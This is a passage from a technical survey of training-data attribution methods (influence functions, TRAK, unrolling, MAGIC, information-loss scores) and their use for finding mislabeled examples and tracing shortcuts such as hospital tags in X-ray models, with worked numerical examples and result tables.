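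The PBRF is a poor predictor of what would happen if someone deleted data and retrained, because its definition holds other predictions in place and retraining can change them. Bae and colleagues retrained only once per deleted example, so noise may explain part of the near-zero correlations, but the estimates did not predict the outcome of an individual run.

The PBRF is better suited to explaining a prediction from a model already in use. But as with leave-one-out retraining, removing one of hundreds of tagged X-rays changes little, because the PBRF also penalizes changes to the predictions on all the others.

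### Learning the scores from retrained models

Researchers who want to predict real retraining need a test that rises above the noise of single deletions. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) presents attribution as a prediction task: given a different training set, predict the model's output. Its main yardstick is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which researchers calculate as follows:

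1. Draw many random groups of training examples, such as 1% of the dataset each, and retrain without each group.
2. Predict the change in a test case's loss for each group by adding up the influence scores of its members.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes, then average it over the test cases.

A score of 1 means that the predictions put the groups in the right order, and 0 is chance.

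The LDS misses some things that matter for data debugging. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that for random groups whose effects add up, the correlation between group totals equals the correlation between the two full lists of scores. The LDS therefore reflects agreement across the whole dataset, not the accuracy of the five examples a person might read. A random 1% of the data also contains only about 1% of the tagged X-rays, so the test never measures what happens when all of them are removed.

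Datamodels estimate the scores directly from retrained models. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output on one test case from ones and zeros marking which examples were in each model's training subset. The coefficient for an example is its influence score. A dataset of 50,000 examples requires 50,000 coefficients, so researchers must train a very large number of models unless they assume that most coefficients are zero.

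TRAK replaces most of that training with an approximation. It treats each trained network as a linear function of its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, estimates the scores in the smaller space, and averages over a few models. Barez and colleagues describe TRAK as comparable in quality to datamodels with much less computation, but results depend heavily on the setting. Nautiyal measured an LDS of only 0.03 for TRAK with five checkpoints on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, in a calculation that took 691 seconds.

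Gradient methods can need even less compute if they store compressed gradients during training. Nautiyal's system added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a billion-parameter language model. On a much smaller transformer, which could be retrained hundreds of times, its LDS was 0.64. On a 160-million-parameter model, no method stood out, because retraining noise limited the score any method could reach.

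### Following an example through the rest of training

TracIn scores an example by the change in test loss at each step that uses it, but later steps can undo much of that change. In the run that used one of the five points per step, the mislabeled point moved θ by −0.75 at step 2. Each of the three later steps moved θ halfway to a correct label, which halved the remaining effect. By the end, only −0.09 was left, which is the difference between the final θ in this run and in a run that skipped step 2.

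Methods based on unrolling calculate this surviving effect. For plain gradient descent, they multiply the example's original effect on the parameters by a factor of I − ηH for each later step, where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and H is the Hessian at that step. In the five-point model, the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. They then multiply the result by the gradient of the final test loss to get the change in loss. Unlike the influence function, this calculation does not assume that training reached a minimum.

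Exact unrolling requires the curvature at every training step. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. Using several segments usually worked better than one. When each method used a single model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than the methods it was compared with. Averaging scores over several models improved the results considerably, and SOURCE then led on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. But every method's correlation fell sharply when the test removed one example instead of a group.

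Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined where such calculations go wrong in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They distinguished errors from describing the training procedure incorrectly, errors from approximating its effects, and small errors from computer arithmetic and hardware. To measure an example's true effect, they repeated a training run with the example left out of a single step and everything else unchanged. This avoids the noise of a new random start, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the example from the entire run.

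The largest error in describing the training procedure came from the optimizer. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows AdamW's updates. The table shows its rank correlation with the true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes) they tried.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
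|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correcting for the optimizer improved the estimates in every case, but at high learning rates most of the disagreement remained for some models. Larger steps make the linear approximation less accurate, and its errors accumulate over the rest of training, so the estimates were most accurate for examples used near the end. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. On small image networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors. A reviewer could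 use them to identify less reliable scores.

### Differentiating through an entire training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the final test loss with respect to the weight on each training example. It works backward from the test loss through every training update, including the internal state of an optimizer such as Adam. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the training examples. To predict the effect of removing an example, the method uses that example's derivative to extrapolate linearly from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0.

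Ilyas and Engstrom also change the target. They split the expected squared error of any prediction of a retrained model's loss into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average loss over runs)² + variance of the loss between runs

No attribution method can reduce the second part, because it comes from randomness in training. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice. MAGIC therefore predicts what would have happened to this particular model if it had been trained on different data with the same random choices.

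For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the losses MAGIC predicted after removing random 1% groups of training examples had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also the right size, which a rank correlation does not test.

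These results depend on smooth training, in which a small change in the data weights changes the slope only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, although researchers can often modify them to make them smooth. The method also needs the full training procedure, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it.

The other obstacle is that each test case needs its own backward pass, which takes about as much computing as training. Because differentiation is linear, a single pass can handle a weighted combination of many test cases, and Chen and colleagues use this to reduce the number of passes. They pair each backward pass with a forward one and reconstruct the individual scores from the results. Their SPELL algorithm chooses the combinations to raise the LDS. The table shows results for 500 test cases on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with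 92 million parameters fine-tuned on short stories.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

SPELL cuts the backward passes by 80% but loses about half the accuracy. Someone with only a few suspicious predictions would do better to run MAGIC on each. The drop from 0.91 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 shows that exact slopes do not eliminate extrapolation error, which grows with the size of the removed group.

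A more basic problem is that MAGIC can fail to produce usable scores over long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, more than standard 32-bit numbers can hold, and 44.7% of the scores were not usable numbers. Limiting this growth produced usable numbers, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which was not distinguishable from chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. Scores from these windows accurately measure a block of text's effect shortly after the model saw it, but not its effect over the entire run.

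### Scoring examples by the uncertainty they remove

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, give up the change in loss as the target. They ask how much less certain the model would be about a test input if a group of training examples were missing. To obtain a measure of uncertainty from a finished network, they approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. The score is

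information loss = ½ ln(variance without the group / variance with all the data)

In the five-point model, if prior assumptions have little influence, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of points. Removing any one point multiplies the variance by 5/4, for a score of 0.11. Removing four points multiplies it by 5, for a score of 0.80, much more than four times 0.11. The measure captures the joint effect of near-duplicates, which methods that add up individual scores do not. But the mislabeled point gets the same score as the correct ones, because the variance does not depend on the labels. The scores also have no sign, so they cannot separate proponents from opponents.

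Tailor and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data to control a model's predictions. They put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed each image's label to the next class. For each test image with a pattern, 50 training images had the same pattern. Information loss ranked all 50 first. Similarity of last-layer features found 98.5% of them, an influence function 5.8%, and TRAK 0.9%, about the same as chance.

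This is probably because the network had fitted the planted images confidently, which makes their loss gradients tiny. Information loss uses gradients of the output instead, and feature similarity uses no gradients. The result is encouraging for finding shortcuts, but feature similarity, a much simpler method, did almost as well.

Some tests removed the top-ranked images of the same class and retrained the model. On images of clothing, removing the images ranked highest by the new method and its variants changed more predictions than removing those ranked highest by the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, their results were close to TRAK's, and on a language task, an influence function did better when the removed groups were small. The new method needs only the finished model and one extra pass over the training data, so it takes far less computation than MAGIC.

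### What another random seed changes

MAGIC removes most of the approximation error in the runs where it works, but it doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text under different random seeds, batch sizes and optimizers. The rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, even though the scores predicted the results of retraining well within their own short windows. A ranking that is accurate for one model can therefore be almost useless for another.

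Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging exact scores over several seeds to estimate the effect on a typical run. With 20 seeds, one prediction would take 20 training runs and 20 backward passes, or roughly as much computing as 40 training runs.

Patterns across types of data held up better in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. Worked arithmetic examples and basic arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and this kind of overrepresentation recurred across seeds and settings. The same two types were equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, so the ranking alone was not enough to tell whether either was useful overall. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing each type and continuing training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount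 of random data.

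## Ranking training examples to find wrong labels

Sorting the training examples by self-influence produces a list with the most suspicious examples at the top. A checker works down the list, correcting wrong labels, until time runs out or errors become too rare to be worth the effort. The developer then retrains the model on the corrected data.

### Why a wrong label scores high

Zhu and Cangelosi describe the model as "bending" to fit a wrong label that the rest of the data contradicts. Ranking examples by training loss also finds many wrong labels, but it misses those the model has already fit.

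In linear regression, self-influence has an exact formula. Leaving out an example with leverage *h* changes its residual from *e* to *e*/(1 − *h*).

In a linear model with squared loss, a mislabeled email can have high leverage and a small residual if it contains a word that almost no other email contains, because the model can use that word to fit the wrong label. An ordinary email with a correct label can have a larger residual.

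| | Mislabeled email with a rare word | Correctly labeled ordinary email |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Leverage | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Training loss | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Loss after leaving the email out | 0.500 | 0.046 |
| Real self-influence | 0.495 | 0.0009 |
| Influence function's estimate | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

Sorting by loss puts the correctly labeled email first, while sorting by self-influence puts the mislabeled one first. The influence function, which reduces to *e*²*h* here, estimates the mislabeled email's self-influence at only a fiftieth of its real value but still ranks it well above the other email. A correctly labeled email with the same residual and leverage would get the same score.

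### Experiments with planted errors

To measure how many errors a ranking finds, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. In their spam experiment, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 training emails from Enron, which planted about 415 errors. They trained a logistic regression on the words in each email and repeated the experiment 40 times, flipping a different set of labels each time. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking in random order.

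Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on CIFAR-10 photographs of automobiles and horses. A logistic regression trained on these labels had a test accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Sorting by representer weight found about as many errors as sorting by influence function, and both did better than random order. But the model retrained after the representer-based corrections was more accurate than the one retrained after the influence-based corrections, so the number of errors found doesn't fully measure how useful a ranking is.

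With the usual classifier loss, an example's representer weight and its loss both rise as the predicted probability of its recorded label falls. Ranking examples by either one therefore gives the same order if both are computed from the same model.

Garima and colleagues planted more plausible errors. They trained a network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, then changed the labels of 10% of the training images to the wrong class that this network scored highest. A cat image was therefore more likely to be relabeled as a dog than as a ship. After they trained a new network on the altered labels, the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points.

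In that comparison, Garima and colleagues computed influence functions for the last layer only, because the full Hessian was too large to handle, so the result does not show what influence functions could find with the whole network. They restricted TracIn to the last layer too, but it still had an advantage because it used checkpoints from throughout training. The other two methods used the final model, which had 99.6% accuracy on the altered training labels and so had fitted nearly all the errors. On MNIST, where Garima and colleagues could apply influence functions to all the parameters, TracIn again found more of the wrong labels.

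Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried self-influence on 8,600 photographs of birds and dogs with 10% of the labels flipped. For a sample of 50 examples, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set (about 950 images). The standard error was 5.9 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be from almost nothing to 23%. The network had only 93% accuracy on the altered training labels, which suggests that it had not fitted many of the errors, and unfitted errors are easier to find. They caution that the method needs much more testing. They also tried heat maps that highlight important pixels, but a mislabeled image's heat map looked similar to the one from a model trained with the correct label.

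Randomly flipped labels are often too easy a test to distinguish between attribution methods. *Integrated Influence* (2025) tested several methods on sets of 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels flipped, and reported similar results for all of them. When Panda and colleagues mislabeled 20% of MNIST, their own method matched TracIn and found only about 4% more of the errors than influence functions, although it beat TRAK by about 14%.

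### How much work the checker has to do

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so changing 10% of the labels produces 5,000 errors. Someone who checked the first 20% of TracIn's ranking (10,000 images) would find about 4,000 of the errors. This would take about 14 hours at five seconds per image. In the same time, they would find fewer than 2,500 errors with either of the other two rankings and about 1,000 in random order. A perfect ranking would put all 5,000 errors first.

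About 40% of those first 10,000 images have wrong labels, compared with about 2.5% of the remaining 40,000, so the checker has good reason to stop after the first 10,000.

Checking the list turns up far fewer errors per image when wrong labels are rarer. In this example, 6,000 of the 45,000 correctly labeled images, or 13%, rank in the first 20%. If only 1% of the labels were wrong and the ranking separated them equally well, a reviewer would have to check about 7,000 images to find 400 of the 500 errors, or one error for every 17 or 18 images. Experiments that plant errors in 10% to 40% of the data therefore make the review look more efficient than it would be on a cleaner dataset.

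Outside an experiment, a developer checking labels doesn't know how many errors remain. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose when to stop. Before training, the developer assigns a random sample of training examples to an invented extra class. Those labels are certainly wrong, so the developer can use their scores to estimate where wrong labels fall in the ranking. This works only if the real errors get scores similar to those of the deliberate ones.

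### Cheaper ways to rank the examples

Self-influence is one of many measurements that can produce such a list. George and colleagues show that most detection methods work the same way: they train a model, measure something about each example, and often combine the measurements from several models or checkpoints. Training loss is the simplest measurement, since it requires only the model's prediction for each example.

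Area under the margin, as *LEMoN* (2024) describes it, averages an example's margin over all passes through the training data. The margin is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. Suppose an image of a cat is mislabeled as a dog. Early in training, the network gives it an 80% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. By the end, those chances are 5% and 90%, so the margin has risen from −0.70 to +0.85. The final margin looks normal, but the average of the two is only 0.08, far below the average for an image whose recorded label the network predicted from the start.

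Confident learning predicts each example's label with a model that did not train on that example, so the prediction doesn't come from a memorized label. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes how the method splits the dataset into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. The method then uses these predictions to estimate how often each true class receives each recorded label. Because the model may be more confident about some classes than others, the method compares each predicted probability for a class with the average among examples labeled as that class. If emails labeled spam get an average spam probability of 90% and an email labeled normal gets a spam probability of 95%, the method treats the "normal" label as a likely error.

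Confident learning is closely related to leave-one-out retraining. When a model memorizes a wrong label, its loss on that example is close to zero, so the example's self-influence nearly equals the loss on it from a model trained without it. Confident learning measures something similar to this held-out loss for the whole dataset with only a few training runs.

### After the model has fitted the wrong labels

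In a more recent comparison, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used labels from real people as well as planted errors. They took image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further for 40 epochs, until the networks predicted nearly all of the wrong labels. The table shows results for a small vision transformer. Each number is the chance that a random wrong label ranks above a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

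| Labels | Share wrong | Final loss | Final self-influence | TracIn, 5 checkpoints | Loss after 2 epochs | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, combined human labels | 8% | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, one person per image | 17% | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human label per image | 39% | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
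| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58% | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41% | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.932 | 0.925 |

Li and colleagues found that self-influence in the final model was no better than training loss at finding wrong labels. They calculated it as TracIn with a single checkpoint, which depends only on the length of the example's gradient and, unlike influence functions, leaves out the inverse Hessian. Their comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for influence functions over training loss, like the one Koh and Liang found. But *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) describes a weakness in both influence functions and TracIn. Self-influence mainly measures the size of a gradient, and a wrong label's gradient can be smaller than a correct label's, even if it points in a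 harmful direction.

TracIn recovered most of the lost signal because its earlier checkpoints were saved before the network had fitted the errors. Sorting examples by loss after two epochs did better in all six cases, without any gradients. It also slightly beat confident learning, which needed four extra training runs. These networks could already recognize many objects before training on the wrong labels, so a network trained from scratch might need more than two epochs before its loss becomes useful. Stopping too early also makes correct labels look wrong. On a dataset of food photographs, the networks predicted fewer than half of the training labels after two epochs.

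If only the final model is available, the pattern of an example's gradient across the parameters may be more useful than the gradient's length. Li and colleagues compare this pattern with the average for each class. They then relabel the example as the closest other class and flag it if the match improves. The method scored between 0.91 and 0.995 across the six cases in the table. It took 14 seconds to check 5,000 images, compared with about 23 minutes for the extra training that confident learning required. For most of the datasets, more than half of the new labels it suggested for mislabeled images were correct.

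Wrong labels were harder to find in text. In nine tests with language models trained to classify text, self-influence computed from the final model averaged 0.556, barely better than guessing. The label-swap method averaged 0.723 and TracIn averaged 0.760. In most of the tests, the final model had fitted nearly all the wrong labels.

Li and colleagues also tested deleting the suspicious images without checking them. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, models retrained after deletion had an average test accuracy of 90.2% with the label-swap method, 90.3% with confident learning, and 85.8% with final loss. About a quarter of the images deleted by final loss had correct labels, compared with 6% for the label-swap method. Deleting is reasonable when wrong labels are common and correct examples are plentiful, but it discards images that a checker could have relabeled.

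### Errors that follow a pattern

All these methods rely on other examples to contradict the wrong label, so wrong labels are harder to find when the same mistake occurs many times. Suppose a model can't tell apart 100 images of the digit 9, 20 of which are labeled as 4s. The model would give each image a 20% chance of being a 4, so the loss would be 1.61 on the wrong labels and 0.22 on the correct ones. Since the images are alike, self-influence is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the image's label. This makes self-influence 16 times as large for the wrong labels.

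If somebody had labeled 60 of the 100 images as 4s, the order would reverse. The loss would be 0.51 on the wrong labels and 0.92 on the correct ones, and the correct ones would also have higher self-influence. A checker would see the correctly labeled 9s first and might conclude that the model had learned the task properly.

Li and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by changing 40% of the labels in certain classes to one similar class, such as from truck to automobile. For CIFAR-10, the table compares these errors with random errors at the same overall rate. It also includes the result for CIFAR-100, where they changed labels in every class this way.

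| Method | CIFAR-10, random errors (20% wrong) | CIFAR-10, similar class (20% wrong) | CIFAR-100, similar class (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.929 | 0.809 | 0.590 |
| TracIn | 0.985 | 0.909 | 0.709 |
| Confident learning | 0.998 | 0.919 | 0.691 |
| Label swap | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.935 |

On CIFAR-100, 44% of the images that confident learning flagged had correct labels. The models were trained on other parts of the data that contained the same confusion, so leaving out an image did not remove the effect of that confusion. The label-swap method performed much better, but correct labels were still the majority in every class, and the method depends on class averages calculated from the recorded labels.

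Another way to find repeated labeling errors is to start with the mistakes they cause. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, took the 4s and 9s from MNIST and relabeled 20% of the training 9s as 4s. They scored each training image by its average contribution to the model's errors on test images, rather than by self-influence. At one threshold, this flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. Out of 11,791 images, a checker would look at about 1,110 and find about 1,070 of the roughly 1,190 wrong labels.

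This is far more efficient than the CIFAR-10 review, but the task has only two classes and the threshold comes from an experiment where the errors were known. The method also needs correctly labeled test images. If the people who mislabeled the training data made the same errors in the test data, many of the model's mistakes would count as correct.

The results were weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. The mislabeled X-rays again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped more with those of the correctly labeled X-rays. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten strongest opponents had altered labels, compared with all ten for an MNIST image.

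Jørgensen and colleagues consider three wrong labels out of ten significant because they altered only 20% of the labels, but that 20% applied only to the positive cases. If about half the X-rays were positive, 10% of all the labels were wrong, and ten X-rays chosen at random would include at least three with wrong labels about 7% of the time. The result for one X-ray is therefore weak evidence. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the images well enough, and that calculating the Hessian for only the last layer may have made the scores less reliable.

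Ye and colleagues also score training examples by their influence on held-out data rather than on the examples themselves. Their influence function for flat minima detected wrong labels better than four older attribution methods in every comparison except one, a measure of precision on the human labels of CIFAR-100.

### Rare examples and ambiguous labels

Rare examples with correct labels also rank high, as Feldman and Zhang found. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses self-influence to look for correctly labeled examples that contradict a shortcut. In a dataset where most young children's X-rays carry a hospital tag, these would include young children's X-rays without the tag. A developer should keep these images because they can train the model to use the bones instead of the tag.

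Small classes are a common problem for these rankings. If a class makes up 1% of the examples, the model has had less opportunity to learn it, and its members may fill the top of the list. George and colleagues describe methods that rank examples within each class or adjust the scores for differences between classes. This helps when the rare group has its own label, but not when it is hidden within a larger class, as when an unusual form of a disease shares a label with more common forms.

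Some examples have no clearly correct label. George and colleagues describe an input that belongs to one class 99% of the time and another class 1% of the time. If such an input has the less common label, that label could be a mistake or a real exception, and collecting more opinions may not settle which. They suggest counting a label as wrong when its true probability is below a chosen threshold, but in practice nobody knows that probability.

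Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST images by self-influence without planting any errors. They judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabeled or ambiguous. Some of the digits labeled 3 looked more like 8s, and one labeled 2 was barely legible. This is encouraging evidence from real data, but the count combines errors a checker could correct with images that are merely hard to read. It also can't show how many errors were further down the list.

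Real errors also tend to cluster in certain parts of the data. George and colleagues collected 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by automatic rules, such as rules that look for particular words. Between 3% and 50% of those labels were wrong, mostly where the rules did not fit the examples or contradicted each other. They warn that testing only on planted errors could lead to wrong conclusions about which methods work. The CIFAR-10 results support this warning, because final self-influence was better at separating out random errors (at a 20% error rate) than human errors (at a 17% error rate).

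### When the checker makes mistakes

The original experiments simulated or assumed a checker who never made a mistake, so their results show the best a review could achieve with those rankings.

When Li and colleagues picked one person's label for each CIFAR-10 image, 5.1% of the labels were wrong in one collection of human labels and 17.2% in another. The table uses these rates as rough estimates of human error in the two CIFAR-10 reviews described earlier. Its figures are for a checker who labels every image from scratch and whose new label always replaces the old one.

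| Checker's error rate | Wrong labels left from 5,000, after checking 10,000 images | Wrong labels left from 500, after checking 7,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5.1% | about 1,500 | about 460 |
| 17.2% | about 2,700 | about 1,300 |

A careless checker improves a dataset with many wrong labels, but would leave a cleaner one, with only 1% of its labels wrong, with more than twice as many errors as before. Even a checker who is right 95% of the time corrects about 380 errors in the cleaner dataset but introduces about 340 new ones. Fourteen hours of perfect checking in the noisy dataset would therefore be far more productive than ten hours of ordinary checking in the cleaner one.

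Real checkers might do better than this because they can see the existing label and keep it when unsure, or worse because the ranking selects images that are unusual or hard to read. Requiring two people to agree on a new label before it replaced the old one would remove most of the new errors, provided the two didn't tend to make the same mistakes.

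## Tracing a shortcut to the examples that taught it

Checking labels one by one cannot reveal a shortcut, so the search for one usually starts from a suspicious prediction, such as an adult's X-ray that the model classifies as a young child's. The developer scores every training example for its influence on that prediction, then looks for a feature that the most influential examples share but that should be irrelevant to the task. That the model uses this feature as a shortcut is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

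### Four children in the hospital data

Koh and Liang's hospital readmission model is the clearest success in tracing a shortcut to its training examples. The original training data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned to the hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which raised the readmission rate among children from 12.5% to 75%. When the model misclassified one child, the four children left in the training data had by far the largest influence scores. The three who had been readmitted pushed the prediction strongly away from the correct label, while the fourth pushed it strongly toward that label.

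Koh and Liang also calculated which features of these four records mattered. If *x* is the input of a training example *z*, the test loss changes with *x* at a rate of

−(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)

where ∇ₓ is the derivative with respect to the input features. The feature marking a patient as a child accounted for much of the four records' influence, so the scores identified both the examples and the reason they mattered.

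This case was unusually easy because only four records determined what the model learned about children, so each had a large effect. If the shortcut were a hospital tag on hundreds of X-rays, the list of influential examples wouldn't be so short.

### Word overlap in language inference

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov looked for a shortcut in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BERT, an early language model, on 10,000 sentence pairs. Earlier researchers had suspected that such models rely on word overlap, answering "yes" when the second sentence repeats words from the first.

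One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered that the second follows from the first. But the most influential training pairs had little to do with the passive voice. One pair contained the same sentence twice, and another matched "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The strongest proponents and opponents all had high word overlap, which suggests that the model may have relied on that overlap to reach the right answer.

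Han and colleagues measured this pattern across the whole training set by fitting a curve of word overlap against influence score. A positive coefficient on the squared score means overlap is highest among the strongest proponents and opponents. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for 30 pairs from HANS, a test set in which the first sentence contains every word of the second. For 50 ordinary pairs it was 0.00065, about a fifth as large. When they added "not" to the second sentence of HANS pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while a similar coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

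They also removed the 10% of training examples that most supported each prediction and retrained the model with five random seeds. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6% on average, but rose by 0.1% when they removed random examples instead. The examples they chose by score therefore did affect the predictions, at least as a group.

It is less certain whether overlap was the reason. The coefficient was almost identical for HANS pairs that the model accepted and pairs that it rejected. Han and colleagues conclude that the model detected the overlap in both cases. The result may also arise because test pairs with high overlap resemble training pairs with high overlap, whether or not overlap decides the answer.

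According to Han and colleagues, finding an artifact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. It may not even be necessary, because a model can fit the examples that contain the artifact so closely that their loss gradients, and therefore their influence scores, become tiny.

### When the background identifies the class

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of background images with no animal in them as the matching class. They examined the 86 most influential training images, the top 1%, for each of 50 inputs with these backgrounds. On average, 91% of those training images shared the input's background, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

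Every bird had sky behind it, so a method that ignored backgrounds and returned other birds would have scored at least as well. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the method traced the shortcut, even though random selection would have scored only about 50%. A more demanding test would include some dogs against the sky and some birds in bamboo, then check which of the two groups ranks higher for a bird against the sky.

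### Removing one example or all of them

Unlike a wrong label, which the rest of the data usually contradicts, a shortcut is taught by many examples that reinforce one another. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, for a hospital tag. The training set has 100 tagged X-rays, all labeled 1, and the model predicts *w* for each. The loss on each X-ray is half the squared error, and training adds a penalty of ½*w*². The best weight is 100/101, or about 0.990. The table compares the sum of the influence estimates with the real change in the weight after retraining.

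| Tagged X-rays removed | Predicted change in *w* | Real change in *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.000098 | −0.000099 |
| 50 | −0.0049 | −0.0097 |
| 99 | −0.0097 | −0.490 |
| 100 | −0.0098 | −0.990 |

The estimate for one X-ray is almost perfect, but it doesn't show that the model would stop using the tag if all 100 were removed. Even one remaining X-ray keeps the weight at 0.5.

Koh, Ang and colleagues tested summed influence scores in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), using logistic regression models for five real datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value, some were clusters of similar examples, and others were random. The predicted and real effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, even though the predictions were often far too small.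 When removing a group lowered the test loss, the predictions did not consistently underestimate the effect.

Summed scores could therefore help a developer decide which of several hospitals to investigate first. Koh and colleagues tested summed scores on MultiNLI, a language inference dataset, grouping the examples by the person who wrote them. The scores had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effects of removing each person's examples. The number of examples a person had written did not predict their influence.

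They also show that the good rankings are not guaranteed. For *k* identical examples, each with leverage *h*, a Newton step gives

effect on a prediction ≈ summed influence / (1 − kh)

In the X-ray example, *h* is 1/101, so the correction is a factor of 2 for 50 X-rays and 101 for all 100. The correction is largest when few other examples constrain the same feature, as when somebody removes every example of a shortcut. Two groups with equal summed scores can therefore have very different effects. Koh and colleagues left open whether their results hold for neural networks.

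Newer methods try to estimate the joint effect directly. *GUDA* (2026) does this for image generators by fine-tuning the full model to unlearn a group, instead of training from scratch without it. But someone still has to define the groups, and a developer who has never thought about hospital tags won't check what happens without the tagged images.

### Finding the exceptions to a shortcut

Self-influence doesn't require a hypothesis, but it ranks confounded examples low. In the X-ray model, the error on each tagged image is about 0.01. If we add one tagged X-ray of an adult, correctly labeled 0, the best weight becomes 100/102, which leaves an error of 0.98 on the adult and 0.02 on each child. Since the influence function's estimate of self-influence grows with the square of the error, the adult's score is 2,500 times as large as each child's.

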